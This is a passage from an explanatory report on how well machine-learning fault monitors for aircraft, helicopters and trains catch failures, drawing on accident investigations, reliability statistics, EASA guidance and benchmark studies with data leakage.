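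The limit did not take into account how fast the bearing was warming. Its temperature had risen by 65°F in 10.9 miles, or about 6°F per mile. At that rate the bearing would reach 170°F about 11 miles beyond Salem, eight miles before the next detector. Software that compared each bearing with its own earlier readings could have flagged this at Salem.

A simple rule could make that comparison without any machine learning. A learned model might do it better, by using records of many trains to distinguish a failing bearing from one whose reading rises for a harmless reason. A learned model could help more with this cause of a miss than with the other three, because the signal exists and the limit ignores part of it. Acting on the comparison would stop more trains, however, and two readings are weak evidence for stopping one.

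The Salem reading was also wrong. Fortune (2024) reports that surveillance footage showed a fire under the car as it passed through the town, and that NTSB investigators said the detector did not get an accurate temperature. The NTSB's *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* notes that the temperature inside a bearing is difficult to measure from outside. A model would have received the same low reading, although even that reading showed a steep rise.

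### A signal that came too late

The third detector triggered a critical alarm and the crew began to slow the train, but according to the NTSB the bearing was by then about to cause its axle to fail. Eleven of the derailed cars were tank cars carrying hazardous materials. Officials later blew open five cars of vinyl chloride and burned the contents, which the NTSB found was the wrong decision.

At 40 miles per hour, a train takes almost half an hour to cover the 19 miles between the second and third detectors. In that time, the bearing went from a non-critical reading to the point of failure. A monitor cannot be relied on to catch a fault that develops between measurements, however good its analysis. The measurements must be close enough together to detect the fault while there is still time to stop the train.

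Just over three minutes before G-REDL's gearbox lost oil pressure, HUMS recorded that the chip detector beside the planet gears had caught metal, and it recorded three more detections soon afterwards. The helicopter had no cockpit warning for that detector. Investigators also found frequencies consistent with a damaged ring gear in the cockpit sound recording, starting at about the same time. The co-pilot radioed that the helicopter was serviceable two and a half seconds before the crew's first warning. If the chip detector had triggered a cockpit warning, the crew might have had time to come down on the sea from 2,000 feet, but only if they had trusted it immediately.

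When a warning comes late, a learned model can help only if an earlier, weaker sign of the fault exists. There was such a sign before the East Palestine derailment, but GE Aviation's model found none in the vibration data from the helicopter G-REDL. Where there is no earlier sign, the remedy is to measure more often and send the results straight to the people who can act on them.

### A signal that staff did not act on

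HUMS recorded a warning from G-REDL's gearbox a week before the accident. On 24 March 2009, the chip detector beside the planet gears detected metal 667 times. Nobody investigated them, because the ground computer displayed no alert. The AAIB found that the computer's summary screens left out alerts if the crew's data card had not closed down correctly.

The next day, 36 flight hours before the crash, technicians found a metal particle on the same detector. They examined it by eye, using a general procedure that the AAIB later described as open to interpretation, and mistook it for silver or cadmium plating. It was steel from the planet gear that later broke.

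The operator's engineers suspected a complex problem, partly because the vibration of another gear also seemed to show a trend. They asked the manufacturer for help by telephone and email instead of using the standard form for HUMS questions. The manufacturer's staff came to believe that the particles were small, that they came from a different detector, and that the technicians had already finished the checks in the maintenance manual. The helicopter went back into service without one of those checks, which was to remove the planet-gear module and look for metal on a ring of magnets inside.

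In a similar earlier accident, a Puma helicopter crashed in Brunei in 1980, killing all 12 people on board. Large amounts of metal had been collecting on the gearbox's magnetic plug for weeks. Jarvis and Sleight recount that maintenance staff misjudged how much metal the manual allowed because they had misunderstood an unfamiliar metric unit.

The HUMS on the S-92 G-WNSR detected a bearing fault in the tail rotor's controls, and staff had a night to act on it. The system recorded a series of exceedances from the bearing on 27 December 2016. An engineer downloaded the data that night and noticed something unusual in the tail gearbox, but did not identify the exceedances. The AAIB's *Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR* attributes this partly to human limitations and partly to how the software presented the data. The software also had an undocumented fault that affected how staff could view the data, and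 staff did not always follow the viewing method in the user guide.

The helicopter left Aberdeen the next morning, and HUMS recorded more exceedances on the first flight. Nobody could see them, because the next download was not due until the helicopter returned. At the second take-off, it swung 45° to the right without pilot input. The crew landed, tried again, found the controls normal and blamed the wind. Five minutes later, while landing on the West Franklin platform, they lost control of the tail rotor. The helicopter hit the deck hard and turned about 180°, stopping near the edge. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that none of the 11 people on board was hurt.

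The crew lost control of the helicopter about a day after the exceedances were recorded. It had spent the night in maintenance, so it flew for only a few hours in between. The operator downloaded HUMS data every five flight hours (AIN, 2018), but even at that frequency, missing one reading could use up most of the warning time. *HUMS Analysis Missed S-92 Tail Rotor Issue* (Osborne) reports that investigators concluded that correctly identifying the exceedances could have prevented the accident.

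The AAIB made two recommendations to EASA in March 2018, and both were closed by 16 January 2026. The first asked for research into collecting vibration data more often. EASA declined, arguing that current systems can already complete a measurement in a few minutes and that the real obstacle is their need for steady flight. The AAIB accepted that answer.

The second recommendation asked EASA to require analysis in near real time, with any exceedance shown to the crew at least before take-off and after landing. EASA amended its guidance in December 2024 to explain how manufacturers can certify cockpit warnings, but left them optional. Its rulemaking group, which included all the manufacturers of large helicopters, considered a requirement unjustified and possibly counterproductive. EASA argued that it would be very hard to make a warning reliable enough to justify an immediate landing, which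 can itself be dangerous. The AAIB replied that it had asked for warnings while the helicopter was on the ground to avoid this problem, and it rated the response "Not Adequate". The accident supports the AAIB's case, because a warning after the first flight that morning would have reached the crew before the take-off at which the helicopter first swung round.

More accurate fault detection would have helped little with either G-REDL or G-WNSR, because the existing monitors had already detected the faults. A learned model might have helped staff decide what to look at first, for example by combining G-REDL's 667 detections with the particle found the next day. But its output would have gone through the same ground computers to staff on the same busy night shifts, and a model that raised more alerts could have made the important alert harder to notice.

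### The CAA's trial of a learned model

The anomaly detector that GE Aviation tried on G-REDL's data came from a five-year research programme for the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which the US and Norwegian regulators and the oil industry helped to fund. The CAA believed that HUMS had contributed significantly to reducing accidents since the early 1990s, but experience in service and tests on gearboxes with deliberately introduced defects had shown that the data could be analysed better.

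GE Aviation built a model of normal vibration for each gearbox component, using condition indicators from Bristow Helicopters' fleet of AS332L Super Pumas. The models were Gaussian mixtures, which describe normal data as overlapping bell-shaped clusters. The software scored how well each new set of readings fitted the clusters, then converted the score into a probability that the readings were anomalous. Each model combined several indicators, so engineers no longer needed a separate limit for each one. Some models were based on the level of the readings and others on their trend, so a component's readings could appear anomalous because they were changing, even if their level was normal for the fleet.

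The developers first tested the system on historical data, which included a gear with a large visible crack. Bristow then used it in service for six months, followed by a second trial. GE Aviation's final report, which Jarvis and Sleight quote, says that the system "out-performed the traditional HUMS analysis" at highlighting helicopter problems and faulty instruments. It also picked out unusual vibration that had not crossed any of the existing limits.

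The CAA judged the method effective and practical, and expected that with this or an equivalent system, HUMS for gearboxes and shafts would become satisfactorily effective. That judgement is hard to reconcile with G-REDL. The CAA's foreword is dated December 2011, a month after the AAIB published GE Aviation's finding that the same method had detected nothing wrong with the failing gear. The trial supports the narrower conclusion that a learned model can make better use of a signal already in the condition indicators.

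Even the size of that improvement is uncertain. During the two trial periods, GE Aviation could not obtain any workshop reports on the gearboxes that operators had removed because of unusual vibration or metal in the oil. Without those reports, it could not determine the gearboxes' condition, so it could not calculate how many alerts pointed to real damage or how many damaged gearboxes the model had classified as normal.

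## How rare must missed faults be, and can that be shown?

An operator needs to know what share of faults a monitor misses before it can safely drop an inspection. How small that share must be depends on how often the part fails and on what else could prevent an accident:

accident rate = failure rate × chance that the monitor misses the fault × chance that all other barriers fail

In a hypothetical example, a gearbox part would fail once in 100,000 flight hours (10⁻⁵ per hour) if nobody intervened, and every failure would destroy the aircraft. The target is at most 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour from this cause. If the monitor is the only protection, it can miss at most 10⁻⁹ / 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁴ of the faults, or 1 in 10,000. If technicians also inspect the part and overlook 1 fault in 100, the monitor can miss up to 1 in 100.

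The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on assessing aircraft systems, applies the same logic to cockpit warnings. If a failure would be catastrophic without a warning, the failure occurring with no warning must be "extremely improbable", meaning about 10⁻⁹ per hour or less.

The last factor in the equation is often the hardest to estimate because the other barrier is often a person. The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew or maintenance errors, so an engineer who enters 1 in 100 for a technician's inspection needs separate evidence for it.

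### Where the 10⁻⁹ target comes from

British regulators worked out the target for Concorde and the rules that followed it. In the 1960s they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly 10% of those accidents to aircraft systems. A new design should do no worse, so all its systems together could cause at most one severe accident in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ an hour. Checking that total would have meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft at once, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 possible catastrophic system failures and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ an hour.

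The JAA's *System Design and Analysis*, guidance from the European authorities that preceded EASA, says regulators assumed the number 100 "arbitrarily". The FAA has kept the target because aircraft designed under this system have proved acceptably safe in service, but says the figure is not an accident-rate goal.

The target is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even if it were met, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

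The 10⁻⁹ figure applies to catastrophic failures of systems on large airplanes, meaning failures that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The limit is about 10⁻⁷ an hour for a "hazardous" failure, which might seriously injure or kill a few people, and about 10⁻⁵ an hour for a "major" one. The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely.

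Other rules cover airframe strength, engine rotors that burst through their casing, and debris from a broken propeller. Helicopters also have their own rules, so the gearbox example uses the airplane target only as an illustration.

The FAA's rule covers equipment installed on the airplane, so it does not cover a model running on an airline's office computer. But a manufacturer's safety assessment can rely on periodic checks that find hidden failures or parts close to wearing out. If such a model replaces one of those checks, the assessment relies on the model instead.

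### What a test can prove

Suppose engineers test a monitor on n real faults and it detects every one. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of that result is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound on m is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For large n it is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1 fault in 10,000, engineers would need to test it on about 30,000 real faults without a miss.

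In the gearbox example, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would produce 30 faults a year.

| Faults tested, all detected | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Time for the fleet to produce them |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1 year |
| 300 | 1% | 10 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 years |

The calculation assumes that the test faults are independent and representative of faults in service, so ten thousand recordings of one damaged bearing count as one fault. Damage that engineers create on a test rig may be easier to detect than damage that develops in flight, in which case the bound is a poor guide to how often the monitor will miss faults in the fleet.

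When a test includes misses, engineers can use the exact binomial interval. For k misses in n faults, the upper end of a 95% interval is the miss rate m at which k or fewer misses would have a probability of only 2.5%:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) [n! / (i! (n − i)!)] × mⁱ × (1 − m)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025

The lower end of the interval is the miss rate at which k or more misses would have a probability of 2.5%. A monitor that misses two damaged bearings out of ten has a measured miss rate of 20%, but the interval runs from 2.5% to 56%, which corresponds to a recall of 44% to 97%.

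Each miss also raises the number of faults needed to show that the monitor meets the target. To show a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 at the table's one-sided 95% confidence, engineers would need about 47,000 faults if the monitor missed one, and about 63,000 if it missed two.

### Why most alarms are false

Healthy flights are plentiful, so false alarms are much easier to measure than misses. But even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when failures are rare.

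Suppose that 1 flight in 10,000 comes just before a failure. A monitor detects 96% of these cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy flights. In a million flights it gives these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure approaching | 96 | 4 | 100 |
| Healthy | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,095 | 989,905 | 1,000,000 |

Only 96 of the 10,095 alarms are real, or about 1 in 105. For half of the alarms to be real at the same recall, the monitor could raise a false alarm on only about 1 in 10,000 healthy flights. A developer who tests on equal numbers of healthy and faulty recordings would not see this problem, because 99% of the alarms in that test would be real.

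The absence of an alarm also gives limited reassurance. The chance that a failure is approaching is 1 in 10,000 before anyone checks the monitor, and 4 in 989,905, or about 1 in 250,000, when there is no alarm. That is about 25 times lower, which is useful but far short of what the gearbox example requires.

### Where to set the threshold

An alarm that is wrong 104 times out of 105 may still be worth acting on. Suppose a model gives a probability p that a part is faulty. If the operator raises an alert, the expected cost of being wrong is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). If it does not, the expected cost is p × C(miss). The second cost is greater when

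p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If an unnecessary inspection costs $10,000 and a missed fault costs $10 million, the operator should raise an alert whenever the probability of a fault exceeds about 1 in 1,000. The alarm in the example, with a fault probability of 1 in 105, is well above that threshold. Many classifiers set the threshold at 50% by default, which would make sense only if a miss cost no more than a false alarm.

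The rule requires an accurate probability, but many models produce inaccurate scores. It must also account for all the consequences of a false alarm, including staff learning to distrust the system.

A threshold that minimizes cost can still leave an unacceptable accident rate. The monitor in the example misses four approaching failures in a million flights. If each would destroy the aircraft and an average flight lasted two hours, the accident rate would be 2 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, or 2,000 times the target. For a catastrophic failure, engineers have to set the threshold from the miss rate they can allow. That threshold may produce so many false alarms that the monitor is unusable.

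### Why repeated looks help less than they seem to

A monitor usually has several chances to detect a slowly growing fault. Suppose it checks ten times and misses half of all faults at each check. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing a fault all ten times is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If they are fully correlated, every check misses the same faults, so 50% remain undetected after ten checks.

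Real cases fall between these extremes, but even a small group of undetectable faults can keep the overall miss rate high. Suppose 10% of faults leave no trace in the sensor data, and the monitor has a 44% chance of missing each of the others at each look, independently of earlier looks. A single look still misses about half of all faults. Ten looks find nearly all the detectable faults but still miss about 10% of the total, roughly a hundred times as many as if all misses were independent.

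The EC225 helicopter crash in Norway was a case of this kind. Six inspections of its chip detectors had found nothing, and more inspections of the same detectors would probably have added little.

Using a second model does not necessarily solve the problem. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. Versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Two models trained on the same fleet's data probably share even more weaknesses, because their training data contains the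 same faults recorded by the same sensors.

The same problem affects the risk equation, which multiplies the failure probabilities of separate barriers. If a monitor and an inspection each miss 1 gearbox fault in 100 and their misses are independent, together they miss 1 in 10,000 and meet the target. If they miss the same faults, they still miss 1 in 100, and the accident rate is 10⁻⁷ an hour, 100 times the target.

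Testing is a poor way to find out whether failures are independent. In an example from Butler and Finelli, two versions of a program each fail 10⁻⁵ times an hour. If the failures were independent, both versions would fail together about 10⁻¹⁰ times an hour. If the true rate were 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher, a 100-year test would probably still show no joint failures. The FAA asks manufacturers to look directly for shared causes, such as a maintenance error that could disable both systems or a leak that could reach both.

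### The case against proof by testing

In the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli at NASA and Littlewood and Strigini in Europe argued separately that testing cannot show extreme reliability in complex software. Butler and Finelli considered a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, which would fail on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. Engineers would wait on average more than a million years for the first failure if they tested one copy, and 114 years if they tested 10,000.

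Fixing bugs during the test does not shorten it enough. The common bugs appear first, so each later one takes longer to find and its removal improves the software less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this pattern for one experimental program and found that 23 bugs would have to be fixed for the program to reach the target, and that the last of them would take about 340,000 years to find.

Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if an observer starts with no knowledge of a program and sees it run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is 50%. An observer who wants a 50% chance of a billion more hours without failure must therefore first see a billion hours without failure, or have strong reasons to trust the program before the test begins.

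Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the test for 10⁻⁹ takes about 16 months. A monitor that analyses one recording after each flight also receives inputs rarely, and a computer could get through years of recordings in hours. But the test also needs tens of thousands of recordings of different real faults, with the true condition of each part, which faster computers cannot provide.

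Simulation could supply the many test cases needed. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. They add that the test itself is then open to doubt, including whether it judges the software's answers correctly. For a health monitor, the main doubt would be whether the simulated faults look like real ones.

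### What other evidence can add

Engineers trust bridges and wings without testing them for a billion hours because they also have evidence from physics, redundancy and experience in service. Each kind of evidence can also support trust in a monitor, though to different degrees.

Engineers can test a mechanical part under heavier loads than it will meet in service and infer that it will survive lighter ones, because its behaviour changes smoothly with the load. Littlewood and Strigini note that engineers usually cannot make this inference about software, since an unusual combination of inputs can trigger a failure without any increase in stress. Physics gives some support to a monitor that looks for a bearing's fault frequency, because engineers know at what frequency the signal should appear and why. Even then, they cannot assume that a monitor that detects slight damage will also detect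 severe damage, because the signal can weaken as the damage spreads. They have even less reason to assume this about a neural network.

Redundancy helps more, because it lowers the reliability that the monitor needs. If an independent inspection finds 99 faults in 100, the monitor in the gearbox example can be allowed to miss 1 in 100. Showing that would take about 300 faults without a miss, instead of 30,000. Littlewood and Strigini describe British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s that took a similar approach. Designers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so any further protection had to come from elsewhere. In 2011 the two researchers stressed that they had never proposed a fixed limit for all software, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

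Service experience is valuable but accumulates slowly. The AW139 fleet flew 4.7 million hours without an accident that might have involved the tail rotor bearing. By the 3/n rule, this record shows with 95% confidence only that such accidents happen less than about 6 × 10⁻⁷ times per flight hour, a bound more than 600 times the 10⁻⁹ target. The JAA says a clean service record "can never be enough" for a single failure that would be catastrophic.

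Experience with a monitor can also leave missed faults uncounted, because an operator learns of one only if somebody later examines the part or the part fails. An operator that drops the inspection because the monitor seems reliable loses the main source of evidence that the monitor is still reliable.

A developer's past successes are weaker evidence that the next project will succeed than people might expect. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has worked in all n previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will work again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the chance of failure in the next is therefore 1 in 12.

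Researchers still disagree about how useful it is to quantify reliability and risk. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Where they can, he thinks engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, warns that expensive analyses claiming to show that accidents are improbable enough are often wrong.

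The argument from other evidence is convincing for a whole aircraft, which has many barriers and a long record of similar designs. It is much less convincing for a new model that is the only protection against a fatal failure. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining different kinds of evidence would support somewhat stronger claims, but that these would still fall far short of the most demanding targets.

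### How EASA treats a model's error rate

Aviation regulators have mostly avoided the problem with ordinary software by not assigning it a failure rate. Instead, they require developers to follow a strict process, with more checks where an error would be more dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini observe that careful development is really evidence that a program may contain no faults. That argument suits a short program that compares a temperature with a limit, but not a learned model, whose developers expect some errors even when the code works as intended.

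EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* includes the model's errors in the safety assessment. Issue 02 of this concept paper, which is preliminary and not binding, asks developers to list the ways the model can fail and choose performance measures that reflect them. For a health monitor, one failure would be reporting a damaged bearing as healthy, and the measure would be the miss rate. Where the assessment needs numbers, developers should use the measured performance to make a cautious estimate of how often each failure will occur.

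Developers must also allow for the generalization gap, the difference between a model's error rates on the data used to develop it and on new data. EASA suggests estimating how large the gap could be and adding a margin to the performance requirement. If the margin makes the requirement impossible to meet, developers can constrain the training further or change the system around the model, for example by adding another barrier.

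EASA cautions that these error rates are averages. A model that misses 1 fault in 1,000 overall could miss 1 in 10 in desert heat, if only 1% of the test faults occurred there. Developers should look for conditions where errors are concentrated, and restrict the model's use there or add protection. If a design relies on redundant items, they should also check that the items' errors are uncorrelated.

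The procedure still requires data. Even if a model misses none of 300 faults, a cautious estimate of its miss rate is 1%, whatever its average score. EASA acknowledges that linking machine-learning probabilities to safety analysis is difficult and needs more research.

When EASA published Issue 02, it had not yet developed a process for the initial risk assessment for maintenance. It also said it would at first refuse applications in which the learned part of a system needed software assurance level A or B, the two highest, which aviation uses for software whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. A model that was the only protection against the loss of an aircraft would probably need one of those levels.

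## How well do models find faults in aircraft?

Researchers test fault-finding models on data from simulated engines, bearings on test rigs, and aircraft in airline service. Models often score above 95% on the simulated and test-rig data and much lower on the airline data. The tests use different measures, so the size of that gap means little. The high scores are also poor estimates of how many faults a monitor would miss in service.

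### Simulated engines

Much of the research on predicting when engines will fail uses C-MAPSS, the simulated jet-engine data that NASA released in 2008. For each flight, the data contain three settings (altitude, speed and throttle) and one reading from each of 21 sensors. Researchers train a model on engines that ran to failure, then test it by having it estimate how many flights are left for engines whose records stop before failure.

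The data come in several sets of varying difficulty. In the easiest, FD001, all 200 engines run in the same conditions at sea level and fail because the high-pressure compressor wears out. FD004 has 497 engines, six combinations of flight conditions, and wear in the fan as well as the compressor. A successor called N-CMAPSS uses conditions from real flights, but the wear is still simulated.

*Predictive Maintenance*, the 2026 study of combat aircraft engines, tested whether a small neural network could identify which of the 100 test engines in FD001 had 30 flights or fewer left. The network found 24 of the 25 such engines and raised false alarms on two of the other 75. The study also tried limits of 20 and 40 flights. The intervals in the table come from the exact binomial formula.

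| Limit | Engines at or below the limit | Missed | Miss rate | 95% interval | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 flights | 16 | 2 | 12.5% | 1.6% to 38% | 1 of 84 |
| 30 flights | 25 | 1 | 4% | 0.1% to 20% | 2 of 75 |
| 40 flights | 28 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 12% | 1 of 72 |

The result at 30 flights is consistent with a monitor that misses one failing engine in 1,000 or one that misses one in five. *Predictive Maintenance* attributes the errors at this limit to borderline cases, such as a prediction of 31 flights for an engine with 29 left, and suggests a safety buffer of about five flights. An error that small would do little harm. But the counts do not show the size of the worst overestimate, which matters more for safety than the number of engines placed on the wrong side of the limit.

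The network did worse on FD004, where its root mean square error rose from 13.3 flights to 15.7 and its total penalty under the NASA score rose from 320 to 1,534. The study attributes part of the increase in penalty to the larger number of test engines, but the penalty per engine also nearly doubled, from 3.2 to 6.2. The study gives a count of missed engines only for the easier set.

Özcan tested 13 models on a similar task, predicting failure within 30 flights. The two best were recurrent networks, which process the flights in order. The GRU had a recall of 96% and the LSTM 94%, while the best of the simpler models reached 89%. However, some of the figures are inconsistent. The GRU had higher precision and recall, so it must have made fewer errors on the same test data, yet Özcan reports higher accuracy for the LSTM (98.1% against 97.5%).

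Özcan warns that results on C-MAPSS's simulated engines may overstate how well the models would work on real ones. Real sensors drift, technicians intervene during an engine's life, and failure dates in maintenance records are less certain than those from a simulator. The simulated test engines also wear out in the same ways as the training engines, so a high score doesn't show that a model would notice an unfamiliar kind of damage, such as a crack.

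### Bearings on a test rig

Laboratory tests use real parts and sensors, and many report almost perfect scores. Liu and colleagues tested AeroGPT, their adapted audio model, on recordings of high-speed aircraft bearings from a rig at the Politecnico di Torino. One set of recordings came from healthy bearings and six sets came from bearings with dents 0.15 to 0.45 mm across in the inner ring or a roller. AeroGPT classified the condition correctly in 98.9% of 7,259 test recordings, and in all 483 test recordings from a second rig, built from a modified aircraft engine.

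Liu and colleagues give AeroGPT's recall on the damaged Torino bearings as 99.07%, but their results table lists that number as the F1 score, which combines recall and precision. If the table is right, recall was about 98.9%, so the difference hardly matters. A much more important issue is how they divided the recordings. They used about four-fifths for training and the rest for testing, and do not mention keeping all the recordings from each bearing in the same set.

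A recording of a damaged bearing contains signs of the damage, but also peculiarities of that bearing and how it was mounted. If the same bearing appears in both training and test data, a model can recognize the bearing and reproduce its label without having learned the signs of damage. Researchers call this data leakage. Recognizing individual bearings would not help in service, where the model has to diagnose bearings whose condition nobody has labelled.

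Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, demonstrated the effect with invented data for 48 bearings, half of them faulty. The data contained three weak signs of a fault and a strong marker unique to each bearing. A classifier using only the fault signs could be right at most 90.3% of the time. When the test samples came from bearings in the training data, logistic regression, a simple model, scored above that limit because it had memorized the markers. It also appeared better than a small decision tree. On new bearings the tree was better, provided that the training data included at least four bearings, so leakage can lead an engineer to choose the worse model.

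The best-known real example involves data from Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. Engineers there used electric sparks to make small pits in motor bearings, then recorded the vibration at several motor loads. Each combination of fault type, size and location came from a single damaged bearing. Many researchers cut the recordings into short pieces and divide them at random between training and test sets. Others train on some loads and test on the rest, but this still puts every damaged bearing in both sets.

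*Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (Rosa, Braga and Silva, 2024) describes an experiment by Hendriks and colleagues in which models had to choose between healthy running and six bearing faults. Their accuracy was 95% when the researchers divided the data by load, but 53% when they divided it by pit size, which put different damaged bearings in the training and test sets. In another experiment that Rosa and colleagues describe, a simpler model's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 69.5%.

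Leakage may not explain the whole drop. Dividing the data by pit size also makes the task harder, because the model has fewer bearings to learn from and has to diagnose pit sizes other than the one it learned from. But leakage still inflates the 53% somewhat, because the university recorded only one pair of healthy bearings, and Hendriks and colleagues had to use it in both training and testing.

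Vieira and colleagues addressed the first problem by testing the same trained model on recordings from bearings it had trained on and from new ones. They concluded that leakage was directly responsible for the difference in scores. On data from Paderborn University in Germany, accuracy was almost 100% when segments of the same recording, or repeat recordings of the same bearing, appeared in both the training and test sets.

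They then tested models on three rigs, using separate bearings for training and testing, and averaged the results over 100 divisions of the data. The table shows the false-alarm rate of the best model for each rig when its threshold is set to find 90% of faults. A false alarm here means reporting a fault that the recording does not contain, even if it contains a different one.

| Test rig | Inner ring | Outer ring | Ball | Cage |
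|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | 7% | 8% | 9% | 46% |
| Case Western Reserve | 27% | 42% | 35% | not tested |
| Paderborn | 24% | 60% | not tested | not tested |

Even with a threshold that misses one fault in ten, most of these detectors would raise far too many false alarms for an airline to act on. The poor result for cages fits Howard's warning that a failing cage may hardly show in the vibration. The Paderborn bearings had damage from wear, which is more like the damage that occurs in service than a machined pit is. Vieira and colleagues attribute the low scores on these bearings mainly to having few different bearings to train on. Training on more bearings improved the results on all three rigs.

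The problem is widespread. Vieira and colleagues checked 18 papers from 2025 on bearing diagnosis, and none of them described testing a model on different bearings from those used to train it. Eight split the recordings into training and test sets at random, nine split them by operating condition, and one did not explain its method. Five of the 18 reported scores of 100%. A few studies of the Paderborn data apparently used separate bearings for training and testing and still reported strong results, including 98.3% in the original paper, but Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce them.

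Using the same bearing in training and testing is sometimes valid. If a model learns from a healthy bearing and is tested on the same bearing after damage develops, it cannot detect the damage just by recognizing the bearing. Monitors that compare each helicopter with its own healthy baseline work this way.

Leakage may not fully explain AeroGPT's scores, but they do not show how well it would perform on a new bearing. If each of the six kinds of damage on the Torino rig came from one bearing, the thousands of recordings cover only six faults. Even if a monitor found all six in a fair test, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be 39%. Liu and colleagues recommend AeroGPT only for first-pass screening, with a person reviewing every critical decision.

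### Airliners in service

The maintenance dataset from the National General Aviation Flight Information Database (NGAFID) is a public source of real flight data. It links flights by one type of light aircraft to unplanned repairs and covers 19 kinds of fault. Özcan notes that the database lacks the detail needed to develop models for jet engines.

*Pneuma* (2026) describes itself as the first large public benchmark from large airliners in service. Researchers from two Beijing universities and China Southern Airlines collected data from 71,451 flights by Airbus A320s and A321s and Boeing 777s and 787s between December 2021 and June 2026. All the faults are in the bleed air system, which supplies compressed air from the engines to the cabin and other systems, or in the electric compressors that supply the cabin on the 787. The benchmark has nine separate tests, each for one type of fault on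 one type of aircraft, such as a leaking duct on an A321.

The labels come from the airline's maintenance records. The 100 flights before each confirmed fault count as warning flights, in which a model should find signs of trouble. A flight counts as normal if it comes more than 500 flights before the next fault and more than 50 after the previous one. The researchers leave out all other flights because early wear or a recent repair might affect the readings.

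The warning label is partly an assumption, because nobody inspected the aircraft after each of those 100 flights. If a fault developed only over the last 20 flights, the other 80 would carry the warning label with no fault to find. A model would be right not to flag those 80 flights, but the benchmark would still count them as missed.

The main score therefore requires only 10% recall. The researchers rank the test flights from most to least suspicious, go down the list until they have found 10% of the warning flights, and measure the precision at that point. If the test set has 100 warning flights and the tenth one found is 40th on the list, the score is 10/40, or 25%. *Pneuma* argues that 10% is enough because detecting ten of the 100 flights before a fault gives an airline time to plan a repair.

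A model that ranked flights at random would have an expected precision equal to the share of warning flights in the test set. *Pneuma* does not state this chance level, but its flight counts imply an average of 18.3% across the nine tests, if the test sets have the same mix of flights as the full data. A score of 25% would therefore be poor. The table compares the chance level with the best classifier, VSFormer, which learned from labelled warning flights, and the best dedicated anomaly detector, Anomaly Transformer, which learned only from normal flights.

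| Aircraft and fault | Chance level | VSFormer | Anomaly Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A320, pressure-sensing line | 14.8% | 100% | 18.4% |
| A320, high-pressure valve | 28.7% | 64.9% | 43.1% |
| A320, pressure-regulating valve | 23.1% | 36.4% | 25.0% |
| A320, duct leak | 16.6% | 65.5% | 23.8% |
| A320, leaking valve with low pressure | 15.1% | 36.6% | 18.5% |
| A321, pressure-sensing line | 12.3% | 56.4% | 10.1% |
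| A321, duct leak | 16.8% | 59.3% | 34.1% |
| 787, cabin air compressor | 24.8% | 28.8% | 28.4% |
| 777, pressure-regulating and shutoff valve | 12.5% | 94.1% | 6.6% |
| Average | 18.3% | 60.2% | 23.1% |

The classifier did much better than chance on average, but its results varied widely. It scored perfectly on one A320 fault and hardly better than chance on the 787's compressor. No model was best in every case. Another classifier, PatchTST, scored 58.7% on the 787. A third, MambaSL, scored 100% for the sensing-line fault on the A320 but 11.3% for the same fault on the A321. A high score on one aircraft type is therefore weak evidence about another, even when the faulty part has the same name.

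The anomaly detector averages less than five percentage points above chance, and on two of the nine tests it does worse than random ranking. In a separate experiment with six general-purpose models, the simple DLinear did somewhat better, at 28.6%. *Pneuma* attributes the weak results to the data, because normal flights differ a great deal from one another and the early signs of a fault are faint.

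This weakness matters for safety because the most dangerous faults are usually too rare to provide enough labelled flights to train a classifier.

Some of the classifiers' errors were too large to fix by slightly changing the alert threshold. *Pneuma* gives an example of a missed fault, in which a classifier gave a faulty flight a low probability of being faulty, and an example of a false alarm, in which the classifier was confident that a normal flight was faulty.

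### From flights to faults

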